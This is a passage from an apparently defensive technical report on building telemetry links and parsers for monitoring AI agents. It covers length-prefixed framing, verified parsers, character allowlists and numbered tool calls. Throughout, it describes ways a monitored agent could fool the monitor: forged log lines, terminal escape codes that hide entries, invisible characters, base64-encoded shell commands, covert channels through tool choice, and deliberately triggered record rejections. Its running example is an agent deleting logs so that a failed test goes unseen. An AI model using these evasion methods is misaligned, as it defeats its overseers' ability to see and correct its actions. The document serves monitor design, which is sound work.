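Nesting creates more lengths that can disagree. Netstrings can contain other netstrings, so a recorder might put the tool's name and its argument inside an outer field as `31:5:shell,19:rm -rf build/ logs/,,`. If damage turned the inner 19 into 99, the command would appear to extend past the end of the outer field. A receiver that checked only whether 99 bytes were available in memory would read part of the next record as part of this command. The receiver has to check that every inner field ends inside the outer one and that the last inner field ends exactly where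 the outer field's contents end.

CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), a binary counterpart to JSON, avoids much of this comparison. Its strings state their length in bytes, but its arrays state only how many items they contain, so an array has no byte length for its items to contradict. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verified CBOR software, shows that a receiver can check nested items with a single counter. The counter starts at 1, falls by one whenever the receiver starts an item, and rises by the number of items that item contains. For an array holding "shell" and the command, it goes from 1 to 2 at the array's header, to 1 at "shell", and to 0 at the command, which completes the message. The counter takes the same space at any depth, so an attacker can't exhaust the receiver's memory by nesting items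 deeply.

CBOR also has an indefinite-length form, in which an array continues until a stop marker, but the verified software rejects it. When this form is mixed with length-prefixed items, the receiver must keep track of how many items remain at each level of nesting, so memory use can grow with depth even for valid input.

Every receiver needs a maximum record length, and the recorder has to split longer texts into numbered parts that fit within it. If the recorder cut them off instead, an agent could write harmless text up to the limit and hide anything after it.

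### Finding the next record after damage

The receiver uses the length prefix to find the start of the next record, so one damaged digit can make it lose more than one record. If "19:" arrives as "99:", the receiver copies 80 bytes too many and then probably finds something other than a comma. It can detect the error this way but can't tell where the next record starts, and on a one-way link it must recover without the sender's help.

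How often this happens depends on how data crosses the link. Isode's *Data Diodes and Semantic Checking at Secure Boundaries*, a white paper from a company that sells boundary software, notes that simple hardware diodes commonly use UDP, which sends separate packets and does not guarantee delivery. If every packet contains only whole records, a lost packet removes only those records, and the receiver can start reading again at the next packet. The danger is greater when a record spans several packets or when software joins the packets into one continuous stream.

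In a continuous stream, designers can use fixed-size frames or resynchronisation markers to recover from a damaged length prefix. If every frame is 128 bytes, for example, the next frame starts 128 bytes after the start of the last one, even if the length prefix is wrong. Short records waste space on padding, and long ones have to span several frames. Fixed-size frames work when bytes change but fail when bytes disappear, because every later frame then starts in the wrong place.

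A resynchronisation marker is a byte sequence that signals the start of a record. After an error, the receiver skips ahead to the next marker. This is risky when an agent writes the content, because the agent can put the marker in its own text and follow it with a forged record. A receiver operating normally would copy the forgery as content, but one that has lost its place may accept it as genuine. A receiver that searches for anything resembling a netstring has the same problem, and would find `4:safe,` in the earlier example.

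The marker is safe only if it cannot occur in the content. One well-known method, consistent overhead byte stuffing, rewrites each record so that it contains no zero bytes, then uses a zero byte as the marker. The rewriting adds about one byte per 254, and the receiver reverses it to recover the exact text. This reintroduces escaping, though in a much more regular form than JSON's.

| Framing of the example session | Total size | Effect of one damaged length | Can agent text create a false boundary? |
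|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths alone, in a continuous stream | 198 bytes | The receiver may lose all later records | Yes, if the receiver searches for the next record |
| Fixed 128-byte frames | 512 bytes | One record lost | No, unless bytes go missing |
| Zero-byte markers with byte stuffing | 206 bytes | One record lost | No |

None of these methods detects damage inside the text, because the receiver copies the text without checking it. A changed letter in a folder name would go unnoticed, so each record also needs a checksum. The recorder can also send every record twice.

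### Length fields in formal language theory

A finite-state machine can recognise any regular language, while recognising a context-free language may also require a stack. Momot and colleagues recommend regular languages where possible and, at most, deterministic context-free languages, which a stack machine can read without guessing. Their main reason is that an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars accept the same messages. No such algorithm exists for context-free grammars in general, so no tool can always determine whether two parsers agree.

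Without a maximum length, netstrings are neither regular nor context-free. The netstrings whose text is only the letter "a", with lengths of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, show why. Their total sizes are 4, 14, 105 and 1,006 bytes, and the gaps between sizes keep growing. That can't happen in an infinite context-free language, because its grammar always allows some part of a long message to repeat, which produces further messages at regular size intervals. A finite-state check can select these netstrings from the full set, and applying such a check to a context-free language always leaves a context-free language. The full set therefore isn't context-free either.

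Setting a maximum length makes the language regular. If no text exceeds 65,536 bytes, the receiver only has to track the length digits read so far and then the number of bytes left, which takes a finite number of states. An ordinary integer counter can replace the tens of thousands of states. The limit also protects the receiver against integer overflow and running out of memory.

Researchers disagree about how useful this classification is for larger formats. Momot and colleagues point out that ABNF, a standard notation for internet grammars, can express length fields. The EverParse paper argues that regular or context-free descriptions of website certificates work only after drastic simplification, because so many fields depend on one another. EverParse instead builds large parsers from small ones and lets a later parser depend on a value that an earlier one read. For a telemetry record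 with four event codes and one bounded length, either approach would work.

### Recognising the whole record before using it

For a telemetry record with text attached, the recogniser would wait for the 16 header bytes, check the event code and length, wait for all the text, verify the checksum, and only then pass the record on. A second check can compare the record with earlier ones, for example by confirming that the sequence number is the next one and that a result follows a tool call.

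To estimate how much such discipline helps, Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that avoiding the mistakes in their catalogue would have prevented 35 of these vulnerabilities. They attributed 13 mainly to checks scattered through the program and 11 to code that went on processing invalid input. These judgements come from researchers who advocate the method, but the share is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if they had misclassified some cases.

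Waiting for the end of a record before using it takes time and memory. Some CBOR libraries let a program use data as it arrives, so an attacker can get the program to use the valid beginning of a message whose end is invalid. Ramananandro and colleagues therefore made their 2025 software validate the whole message first. In their test with a 100-megabyte message of 100 million numbers, validation took 2.67 seconds, about the same as in two unverified libraries. Reading the numbers afterwards took 4.92 seconds, compared with 2.91 and 2.68 seconds in those libraries. On a one-way link, a separate program can store the packets before validation, so that slow validation doesn't cause losses.

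Validation also fails to protect the monitor if later programs parse the original bytes again in their own way. When two programs interpret the same input differently, the mismatch is called a parser differential. On Android phones, one program checked the signature on an app package and another installed it. They read the package's contents differently, so an attacker could install something the first program had not verified. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both. Length fields also cause parser differentials. In the interview with Farrow, Bratus quotes the security researcher Dave Aitel on attacks that make web servers interpret the length of a request differently.

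Standardised binary formats are just as prone to this. In *VUPER*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a verified parser for a compact encoding used in mobile networks and compared it with 11 existing parsers, four of them commercial. They found 20 types of inconsistency. Some parsers ignored limits on values, and some returned corrupted values. They used some of these inconsistencies to build four working attacks on two widely used open-source phone-network programs. A monitor can avoid most of the problem if its alarm software, archive and analyst's screen all take their fields from the output of a single recogniser.

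Canonical encoding leaves fewer cases where the programs can give different results. For example, Bernstein's ban on extra zeros makes `19:` the only way to write a length of 19. Ordinary CBOR has five ways to write the length of the 19-byte command, because the number can fit in the first byte or take up one, two, four or eight more bytes. CBOR's deterministic version requires the shortest form and also fixes the order of named fields.

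A single encoding is especially important when a system identifies records by digest. Bitcoin identified transactions by a digest of their bytes, but the same transaction had several valid encodings. In February 2014, according to research cited in the EverParse paper, the network confirmed about 30,000 transactions under a different identifier from the one submitted. Someone who searched for the original identifier could have concluded that the payment had failed. A stored record could seem missing in the same way if a telemetry archive accepted more than one encoding of it. A single encoding also makes copies easy to compare, because two undamaged copies of one record must be identical byte for byte.

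This makes the format harder to extend. An older receiver that skips fields it does not recognise will lose them when it rewrites the message, so the new bytes won't match the old ones. Zhou and colleagues prove strict uniqueness for messages without unknown fields and a weaker property for the rest. They reject the simpler policy of refusing all unknown fields because phone networks constantly mix equipment of different ages. Refusal is more practical for a telemetry link, which usually has one sender and one receiver under the same management. But the receiver can't signal to the sender which version it supports, so operators have to upgrade the monitor before the recorder.

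### What EverParse proves

Tests can show that a parser handles many inputs correctly, but an attacker may find one that nobody tried. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research and collaborators, takes a short description of a binary format and generates C code together with mathematical proofs that a computer checks. If *p* is the parser and *s* the function that turns messages into bytes, the proofs establish these properties:

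- Memory safety: the parser never reads or writes outside its buffers, uses memory it has already released, or lets a length calculation overflow.
- Correctness: *p*(*s*(*m*)) = *m* for every valid message *m*, so parsing recovers exactly what the sender encoded.
- One representation per message: if *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) for two byte sequences, then either *x* = *y* or the parser rejects both.

The first property covers the buffer overrun in rsyslog and the wrapped sum in Bernstein's sample code. Proving the third amounts to proving that the encoding is canonical. The effort depends on the size of the format. The full set of messages for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, took 1,601 lines to describe and 46 minutes to verify. Bitcoin's block format took 31 lines and about two minutes, and a telemetry record would be simpler still.

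The checking program can still be fast. EverParse's Bitcoin checker processed data about 30 times as fast as the standard Bitcoin software, but this overstates its advantage because the standard software also built data structures that a program could use afterwards.

To rely on the proofs, users have to trust the proof assistant F\*, the automatic theorem prover behind it, the program that translates the verified code to C, and the compiler that translates the C to machine code. The team fed the compiled Bitcoin checker more than 21 million test inputs and found no bugs, which gives some reassurance about the compilers. The proofs do not cover timing, so the time the parser takes may reveal something about confidential data. That matters less here because a sender on a one-way link gets no reply whose timing it could measure.

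A mistake in the format description is a more practical worry. Ramananandro and colleagues argue that such a mistake can't make an EverParse parser insecure, and at worst makes it incompatible with other software. For a monitor, incompatibility is a security problem, because a parser that rejects valid records leaves the monitor without evidence. If the description requires all tool output to be valid text, for example, an agent could cause a rejection by printing a few stray bytes. Tool output should therefore be sent as raw bytes, with any limit on characters applied separately.

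The 2025 work extends EverParse to CBOR and to CDDL, a language for describing which CBOR messages a program accepts. It includes the first proof that deterministic CBOR has exactly one encoding per item. Its code generator rejects ambiguous descriptions, such as a choice between "a number" and "anything", where a number would fit both. When the team applied the tool to a standard for signed messages, they found two places where the published description did not match the standard's prose, so such errors are evidently a realistic risk even in widely used standards.

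The CBOR tools do not support floating-point numbers, but a telemetry format can avoid them by using whole milliseconds. The tools also exclude descriptions that refer to themselves, because these would allow unlimited nesting, which could exhaust memory. The code works in a way that keeps stack use constant, but the formal proof does not cover this property.

*VUPER*, which uses a different proof assistant, shows that a verified parser can still be slow for awkward formats. Its parser ran about four times slower than ordinary C libraries, and Zhou and colleagues intend it mainly as a reference for testing other parsers. The difficulty comes partly from an encoding that packs fields into individual bits, which a telemetry designer can avoid by making every field a whole number of bytes.

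*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) uses EverParse to enforce a security policy by writing the policy into the format description, so that any request that parses is also authorised. The requests arrive as web traffic, which is text, so a separate verified program must convert them first. This approach suits a server that must refuse forbidden requests, but it would be a mistake in telemetry, because a grammar that accepted only permitted tool calls would reject the records of forbidden ones, which the monitor most needs. The telemetry grammar should check only a record's form, leaving a later program to check whether the call was permitted.

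### Syntax checks in hardware

Verified software still runs on an operating system that an attacker might compromise in some other way. Some data diodes move the check into hardware. According to Isode, an import diode made by OakDoor lets data through only if it conforms to SISL, a small text format. A program on the sending side converts files or messages to SISL, the diode checks them, and a program on the receiving side converts them back. The check runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the manufacturer configures for one task. Isode notes that users usually can't reconfigure such hardware, which limits what it can do but also protects it from tampering.

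For agent telemetry, this would put a recogniser in front of the monitor's ordinary code, so a malformed record would never reach the software that stores packets. But the conversion programs remain part of the parse surface, and the one on the receiving side has to be written as carefully as any other parser.

The diode checks only syntax, as Isode says, so something else has to check what the data means. A well-formed record can still contain a result for a tool call that never took place, or an instruction aimed at a language model. Isode recommends adding a software guard that inspects the messages. It sells one, but the limitation is real whoever supplies the second check. Some of the missing checks are simple, such as matching each result to an earlier call, but judging whether the agent's reasoning is honest is hard.

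### Handling a rejected record

Momot and colleagues recommend that programs reject invalid input entirely rather than repair it by, for instance, adding a missing end marker or dropping only the faulty part. They say PDF and Flash files were popular with attackers because software tried to correct broken files. Attackers could use the correction step to assemble an attack, and scanners could not tell malicious errors from harmless ones.

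If a monitor on a one-way link discarded a rejected record, it would lose the evidence for good. An attacker who could cause a rejection at the right moment could also hide a record from the monitor. Repairing the record would be no better, because the monitor might then reason from words the agent never wrote.

It is safest to reject the record for all normal processing but keep its bytes. The receiver can store them unparsed in a separate quarantine, with a fixed size limit so that bad records cannot fill the disk. It writes a short numeric entry in the main log, giving the arrival time, the number of bytes and a code for the failed check. This entry should not quote the rejected bytes, because that would pass them to the programs that the recogniser protects. If the record's header can't be trusted, the receiver should not copy its sequence number either. The gap in sequence numbers between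 the valid records before and after it will show what is missing.

If a second copy arrives intact, the monitor can use it and mark the gap as filled. Until then, it must treat the session as incomplete. The monitor should raise an alarm if two valid copies have the same sequence number but different contents, because the checksum should have caught random damage. A single damaged packet may only need to be noted, but repeated rejections suggest a faulty recorder or an attack. An operator then has to act through a separate channel, for example by pausing the agent and inspecting the recorder directly.

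## Restricting which characters may appear

A length prefix lets the receiver copy an agent's text without examining it, so any byte the agent writes can reach the programs that later store, search or display the record. An allowlist limits this by naming the only characters a text field may contain.

### How the check works

The simplest allowlist is a table with 256 yes-or-no entries, one for each possible byte value. The recogniser looks up each byte of the field and stops at the first "no". The table takes up 32 bytes of memory, and the 19-byte command from the example session needs 19 lookups. Each lookup depends only on the current byte, so the recogniser doesn't need to store anything between lookups.

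A program can check for printable ASCII (the letters, digits, punctuation and space on an English keyboard) with two comparisons per byte instead of the table, because the 95 characters have the codes 32 to 126.

Other writing systems need Unicode, which gives each character a number called a code point. Unicode has 1,114,112 code points, of which about 155,000 had an assigned character in 2024, according to *RFC 9839*, a 2025 internet standard by Bray and Hoffman. Text usually arrives as UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per code point, so the recogniser must store up to three bytes while it assembles each one. It must also reject overlong encodings. For example, a filter that looks for the slash's normal byte would miss the invalid byte pair C0 AF, which a careless decoder then turns into a slash.

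After decoding, the check is again one test per character. Each function in pkg.go.dev's *rfc9839* (2025), a small library for the Go programming language, takes one code point and returns true or false.

### Which characters to allow

The command `rm -rf build/ logs/` passes a printable-ASCII check unchanged. Allowing only the 36 lower-case letters and digits would exclude its three spaces, two slashes and hyphen. That restriction suits tool names and identifiers, such as "shell", but few commands.

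Bray and Hoffman define three larger sets. "Unicode Scalars" leaves out only the 2,048 surrogates, which have meaning only in pairs in the UTF-16 encoding. "XML Characters" also leaves out two noncharacters (code points that Unicode does not intend for exchange between programs) and 29 of the 62 obsolete control codes. "Unicode Assignables" leaves out the surrogates, all 66 noncharacters and all 62 obsolete control codes, but still allows 1,111,936 code points, including tab, newline and carriage return. Bray and Hoffman call this a low bar, and suggest that designers of fields for human readers consider the stricter rules in RFC 8264.

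*PRECIS Framework* (RFC 8264; Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017) defines two classes of text. The IdentifierClass, for names, allows letters and digits from most scripts and all printable ASCII except the space, so the example command fails only because of its three spaces. The FreeformClass, for passwords and nicknames, adds spaces, symbols and punctuation from other scripts. Both classes forbid control codes, including the newline, and most invisible characters.

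These stricter rules make the check more complicated. Some scripts need an invisible character called the zero-width joiner, which PRECIS allows only in suitable contexts, so the recogniser has to check neighbouring characters. PRECIS also forbids code points that have not yet been assigned a character. This creates a parser differential, because a program built for one version of Unicode can accept a record that a program built for another version rejects. Bray and Hoffman advise against excluding unassigned code points because Unicode regularly assigns more of them. Saint-Andre and Blanchet concede that supporting only ASCII is often the safest choice.

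The table compares the sets. "Allowed" means that the fault can still occur.

| Source of the fault | Lower-case letters and digits | Printable ASCII | XML Characters | Unicode Assignables | PRECIS FreeformClass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newlines and carriage returns | Removed | Removed | Allowed | Allowed | Removed |
| Escape and similar control codes | Removed | Removed | Partly removed | Removed | Removed |
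| Invisible characters | Removed | Removed | Allowed | Allowed | Mostly removed |
| Text-direction overrides | Removed | Removed | Allowed | Allowed | Removed |
| Look-alike letters from other scripts | Removed | Removed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| ASCII symbols that act as commands or markup | Removed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Faults in logs and on screens

Length prefixes stop a newline from creating a false record on the link, but not after another program exports the records to a plain log with one entry per line. If the agent's message is "Done.", then a newline, then "14:02:11 operator approved deletion", the second line looks like a separate entry in the exported log. An allowlist that permits newlines, as all three RFC 9839 sets do, leaves this forgery possible. Excluding newlines doesn't fully prevent it, because some programs also break lines at the line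 separator, a rarer Unicode character that Unicode Assignables includes.

Terminals, the text windows in which many analysts read logs, treat some characters as instructions. The escape character, code 27, starts a control sequence. Following it with `[2K` erases the current line, and following it with `[1A` moves the cursor up one line. An agent could combine these sequences to hide the previous entry from an analyst who prints the log, although the entry remains in the file. Without the escape character, the terminal just displays `[2K` as text. XML Characters excludes escape but keeps code 155, which some terminals accept in place of escape and the bracket. Carriage returns can also hide text, because they send the cursor back to the start of the line, where later characters cover earlier ones.

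Invisible characters can make different strings look the same. If an agent puts a zero-width space inside the word "logs", a reader sees "logs" but a search for that word fails. Unicode also has a block of invisible tag characters with a counterpart for each printable ASCII character, so an agent could write a whole sentence that a program can read but a human can't see.

A text-direction override reverses the display order of the characters after it. Placing one between "report" and "fdp.exe" in a file name makes the name appear as "reportexe.pdf", so a program looks like a document. PRECIS forbids the override but allows Hebrew and Arabic letters, which can also change the displayed order of nearby numbers and symbols. Saint-Andre and Blanchet say there is no widely accepted way to display such mixed text safely beyond Unicode's own ordering rules.

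### Handling forbidden characters

Agents will often produce forbidden characters in ordinary work, such as the newline in a two-line script, so the recorder needs a rule for converting them before it sends the record. If it refused text containing them instead, an agent could keep a command out of the telemetry by adding an emoji. With conversion in place, any forbidden character that reaches the monitor indicates damage or a faulty recorder, so the monitor's recogniser can reject it.

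Bray and Hoffman consider rejection and replacement reasonable but warn that silently deleting bad parts of a string is a known security risk. For example, a keyword filter might miss "logs" with a zero-width space inside it, and a later program that deletes invisible characters would restore the word.

The table shows what four treatments do to `rm -rf café/` if the field allows only printable ASCII.

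| Treatment | Text the monitor receives | What the monitor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | None | That the agent ran something |
| Replace | `rm -rf caf?/` | That the agent ordered a deletion, but not the exact folder |
| Transliterate | `rm -rf cafe/` | That the agent ordered a deletion, but with a folder name that may belong to another folder |
| Encode | `rm -rf caf%C3%A9/` | The exact command, after decoding |

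Unicode has a replacement character, but it isn't in ASCII. A question mark is an imperfect substitute because the agent could have written one itself. The recorder can resolve the ambiguity by sending the number of replacements as a separate numeric field. Replacement works well for an occasional decorative symbol, but a message in Arabic would become a row of question marks.

Transliteration replaces a character with its nearest equivalent in the allowed set. It keeps text readable but can make different names identical, and Saint-Andre and Blanchet warn that such conversions are rarely reversible. Even with lower-casing, the original "StPeter" cannot be recovered from "stpeter".

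Conversion can also create forbidden characters. Suppose a monitor accepts many scripts but forbids the dollar sign. The full-width dollar sign in some East Asian text has a different code point, so it passes. If a later program converts full-width characters to ordinary ones, a dollar sign appears after the check. PRECIS therefore requires programs to make all conversions before checking the characters. Some conversions produce text that needs converting again, so programs that follow PRECIS should repeat the process up to three more times and reject text that still changes.

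### The cost of encoding, and what decoding restores

Encoding keeps the exact text by writing its bytes in a smaller alphabet. Base64 splits each group of three bytes into four 6-bit numbers and writes each number as one of 64 characters. The 19 bytes of the example command make six full groups and one partial group, which base64 fills out with equals signs. Seven groups of four characters give 28:

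`cm0gLXJmIGJ1aWxkLyBsb2dzLw==`

Hexadecimal writes each byte as two characters from 0 to 9 and a to f, so the same command takes 38:

`726d202d7266206275696c642f206c6f67732f`

The session's three texts grow from 134 bytes to 184 in base64 and 268 in hexadecimal. Hexadecimal takes more space, but it fits in the 36-character set and is canonical, with one spelling for each text, if the format requires lower-case letters. In the base64 example, the "w" before the equals signs carries four unused bits, which many decoders ignore. Sixteen spellings therefore decode to the same command in those decoders, so a strict recogniser must reject any spelling whose unused bits are not zero.

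The percent signs in the earlier table come from a more compact method that encodes only forbidden bytes and the percent sign itself. The example command contains neither, so it stays readable and 19 characters long.

Encoded text can pass through a log, a terminal and a web page without triggering anything. But a search for "rm -rf" won't find it in base64 or hexadecimal, so the monitor has to decode the field first. Decoding restores every newline, escape character and direction override the agent wrote, and the faults they can cause. Encoding therefore helps most when only one program decodes the field and the rest treat it as an opaque string. That program has to check or escape the decoded text before sending it to a screen.

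The same problem arises with JSON. Bray and Hoffman give an example that consists entirely of printable ASCII:

`{"example": "\u0000\u0089\uDEAD\uD9BF\uDFFF"}`

After a JSON parser decodes the escapes, the string contains two control codes, an unpaired surrogate and a noncharacter. Different libraries respond to this string unpredictably. A check on the raw bytes would pass the message, so the allowlist has to apply to the decoded text.

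An agent can also encode text itself. If it pipes the base64 version of an "rm -rf" command through a decoder into a shell, the record contains only printable ASCII, but a pattern search for "rm -rf" finds nothing. The recorder can't undo every encoding an agent might choose.

### Log4Shell and commands in printable text

Printable ASCII contains no control codes, but programs can give a special meaning to any sequence of ordinary characters. Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j logging library that became public in December 2021, is one example. A review of the incident published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes Log4j as part of millions of systems.

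Log4j had a feature that replaced certain strings when it wrote a log entry. In JFrog's *Log4Shell 0-day vulnerability*, a harmless example logs `Running ${java:runtime}`, and the log then contains `Running Java version 1.7.0_67`. The dollar sign and braces marked the text as a lookup. Lookups through a Java interface called JNDI could fetch software from a remote server and run some of its code. According to Apache, which maintains Log4j, anyone who could control a log message could run code this way when lookups were on.

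An allowlist of 95 characters would have let the attack through because the attack needed only letters and common punctuation. Removing the dollar sign and braces would have blocked these lookups, but shell commands use the same characters for variables. Other symbols can cause trouble in other programs. Quotation marks can end a string in a database query, angle brackets can start markup on a web page, and a spreadsheet may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The 36-character set excludes all of these symbols, but most commands need some of them.

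A one-way link wouldn't necessarily have stopped Log4Shell. It prevents the monitor from contacting the agent's side, but Log4j might still fetch the attacker's code over another network connection. Blocking all of the monitor's outgoing connections would prevent that, but the simpler lookup would still damage the evidence by putting a Java version number in the log that the agent never wrote.

The lasting fix was to change the program. CVELogic's *CVE-2021-44228* records that Log4j 2.15.0 turned the dangerous behaviour off by default and that 2.16.0 removed it completely. The 2.15.0 fix was incomplete in some unusual configurations, and Apache rated the remaining flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10. Software on the monitor's side should never interpret logged text, whatever characters the allowlist permits.

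### How much a restricted field can carry

An allowlist limits which characters an agent can send, but has less effect on how much information it can send. A field of *n* characters from an alphabet of *k* can carry up to *n* × log₂ *k* bits.

| Field | Bits per character | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Event code with four possible values | – | 2 bits |
| 19 hexadecimal characters | 4 | 76 bits |
| 19 lower-case letters or digits | 5.17 | about 98 bits |
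| 19 printable ASCII characters | 6.57 | about 125 bits |
| 19 unrestricted bytes | 8 | 152 bits |

With one more printable character, the 125-bit field could hold a 128-bit encryption key. Cutting the alphabet from 95 characters to 36 excludes most commands but reduces the capacity by only 21%. The alphabet would have to shrink to nine or ten characters to halve the capacity, which halving the field's length would do with any alphabet. A designer who wants to limit how much an agent can send should therefore shorten the field first.

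These figures are upper limits, and ordinary English carries much less information per character. But a small alphabet still allows ordinary English. With only lower-case letters and spaces, the agent's reasoning in the example session would read "the build folder is large i will also delete the logs so the failed test is not seen", which means the same as the original. The agent could also use those 27 characters to write plain-language instructions to a model. A character allowlist can greatly reduce the surface exposed to parsers and screens, but it leaves most of the interpretive surface in place.

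### What the monitor loses

Outside English prose, the losses can be serious. A printable-ASCII field can't directly hold a user's request in Hindi or a formula with symbols such as ≤ and √, though it can hold formulas in LaTeX, which writes such symbols as ASCII commands. Source code can lose non-English text, as well as line breaks and tabs, which affect how code runs in some programming languages. The recorder can keep line breaks by sending each line as a separate field.

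The recorder must preserve file names exactly because Linux allows any byte in them except a slash and the zero byte. The letter é can be one code point or an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two forms look identical but can name two different files in the same folder. PRECIS recommends converting text to a standard form that merges them. This helps when comparing usernames but could make a monitor report the wrong file, so the recorder should encode file names instead of converting them.

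How much reasoning an ASCII-only format would lose depends mostly on the language of the prompt. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave models English and Chinese versions of the same maths problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, mixed the two languages in 77.4% of its responses to the Chinese versions and 0.6% of its responses to the English versions. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 27.1% and 0.0%. With an ASCII-only format, a monitor would therefore miss very little Chinese text when the user writes in English.

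The Chinese results understate the loss for other users. In QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese prompts, an average of 4.28% of the tokens were in another language. An ASCII filter would keep the English and remove the Chinese.

With other languages, what a filter removes depends on the model. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 languages and found the most mixing when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. Mixing also increased with task difficulty, so a filter could lose more on harder tasks. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined 7,000 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. When models mixed languages, prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese, while most other languages led to reasoning mainly in English. An ASCII-only monitor could therefore lose both an Arabic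 request and the Chinese reasoning that followed it.

Telling a model which language to use doesn't reliably solve this. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason in the language of the problem. One small DeepSeek model did so for 97.9% of easy Bengali problems but only 1.6% of medium ones, while its accuracy rose slightly. A Qwen model given Arabic problems never reasoned in Arabic and most often used English. A printable-ASCII field could then preserve most of the model's reasoning but not the user's Arabic request.

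A character filter can remove important words even from reasoning that is mostly in English. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1, a model trained to reason in English, on prompts in four other languages. At least 92.5% of its sentences were entirely in English. In most of the others, s1 quoted a word or phrase, often from the question, and then worked out what it meant. A filter that replaced the quoted characters would remove the words being explained but keep the explanation.

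Some foreign characters may be noise. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often mixed random words and non-English characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated one of the R1 tests through a different hosting provider and got an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30. The same model can evidently produce much cleaner text under different conditions, so operators should measure which characters appear in their own agents' output before choosing an allowlist.

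Such a measurement should also count symbols. Studies of language mixing don't usually count curly quotation marks, arrows or emojis in English text, so their low figures for English can't be used to estimate how often an ASCII filter would alter a record. Most of the figures also come from maths and logic problems rather than sessions in which agents use tools. The number of forbidden characters in each field could be a useful warning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives its lowest legibility score to reasoning in a different language from the prompt, and this count would catch many such changes.

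Operators could also restrict which characters the model can generate. Wang and colleagues blocked all tokens outside a chosen script while the model reasoned. Forcing the model to use Latin or Chinese script improved its accuracy on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles. With Latin script, accuracy on the Hindi puzzles rose by 44% to 115%, depending on the model.

However, the best script depends on the task. When Li and colleagues restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to reasoning in Chinese, its accuracy on the Chinese maths problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. On questions from China's college entrance exam, though, Chinese-only reasoning did better than mixing languages. A rule that forced every agent to reason in Latin script could therefore make some less capable. It also would not change the script of user messages, file names or tool results.

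## Numbered tools with unread arguments

An agent limited to a restricted alphabet can still choose words that a person or a model will read. A format with numbered tools prevents this only for tool calls. It records a number in place of the tool's name, followed by the arguments as an opaque blob.

### How the recorder sends a call

Before the session starts, the operator gives the recorder and the monitor the same table. It might have room for 64 entries and begin like this:

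| Number | Tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any tool that is not in the table |
| 1 | Read file |
| 2 | Write file |
| 3 | Shell |
| 4 | Fetch web page |

When the agent calls the shell in the example session, the recorder finds the number 3 in the table. It writes the usual 16-byte header, with 19 as the length of the arguments, then one byte for the tool number and the 19 bytes of the command. The record takes 36 bytes. After the receiver has read the header and recognised a tool call, it has three things left to do:

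1. It checks that the tool number is between 0 and 63.
2. It checks that the length is within the largest size it accepts.
3. It waits for that many bytes and copies them to storage.

The receiver doesn't parse names, escapes or nested objects, and it processes the blob the same way whether it holds a shell command, an image or broken JSON. It still verifies the checksum and sequence numbers, as it does for any length-prefixed record.

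To display the call, the monitor looks up tool number 3 in its own copy of the table and prints "shell". The reader sees a word the operator chose and none of the 19 bytes the agent wrote, so the call adds nothing to the interpretive surface until someone opens the blob.

Other software on the monitor's machine must not read the arguments either. Virus scanners and search indexers open files automatically, and many of them choose a parser by a file's first few bytes. The receiver should keep blobs where such programs cannot reach them and name each file by its sequence number rather than text from the blob.

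### What the numbers show

The monitor can use the numbers and timestamps to count the calls to each tool, follow their order and calculate their rate. If a task should only involve reading, a single call to "write file" shows that the agent went beyond it. A rule can also require a call to "request approval" before every call to "send payment". An unusually high call rate may mean that the agent is stuck in a loop.

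A number from a table of 64 entries carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so 100 calls carry at most 600 bits, or 75 bytes. An agent could use its choice of tools as a code, and 22 calls would be enough to send a 128-bit encryption key. But the agent would have to run every call, so this would be slow and might look odd.

The numbers usually carry less information in practice, because agents rely heavily on a few tools. If an agent makes 95% of its calls to the shell and divides the rest evenly among the other 63 tools, each number carries only about 0.6 bits on average.

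The shell is a general tool, so nearly all the meaning of a call is in its arguments. The monitor receives a 3 for the command that deleted the build folder and the logs, but it would also receive a 3 if the agent had deleted only the build folder, run the tests or copied the source code to another machine. A browser has the same problem, since one "open page" tool can both read documentation and post a secret to a public website. Tool numbers would also not have shown the agents' messages in the Hugging Face incident.

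Operators can make the numbers more informative by replacing the shell with narrow tools such as "run tests" and "delete build output". However, the agent can then do only what somebody foresaw. This may be acceptable for an agent that issues refunds, but a coding agent would be much less useful.

### Intrusion detection from the order of system calls

Security researchers have tested a similar idea on ordinary programs. When a Unix program needs to open a file or start another program, it makes a system call, a numbered request to the operating system with arguments attached. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tested whether the order of these calls could reveal an intrusion, ignoring the arguments and the timing.

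Their method first learns what is normal for a program. It slides a window along a record of the program's calls and notes which calls follow each call one place later, two places later and so on. They give this short sequence as an example:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

If the method looks three places ahead, the eight calls form 18 pairs. If the fourth call in a later run is `open` instead of `mmap`, four of the 18 pairs are missing from the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

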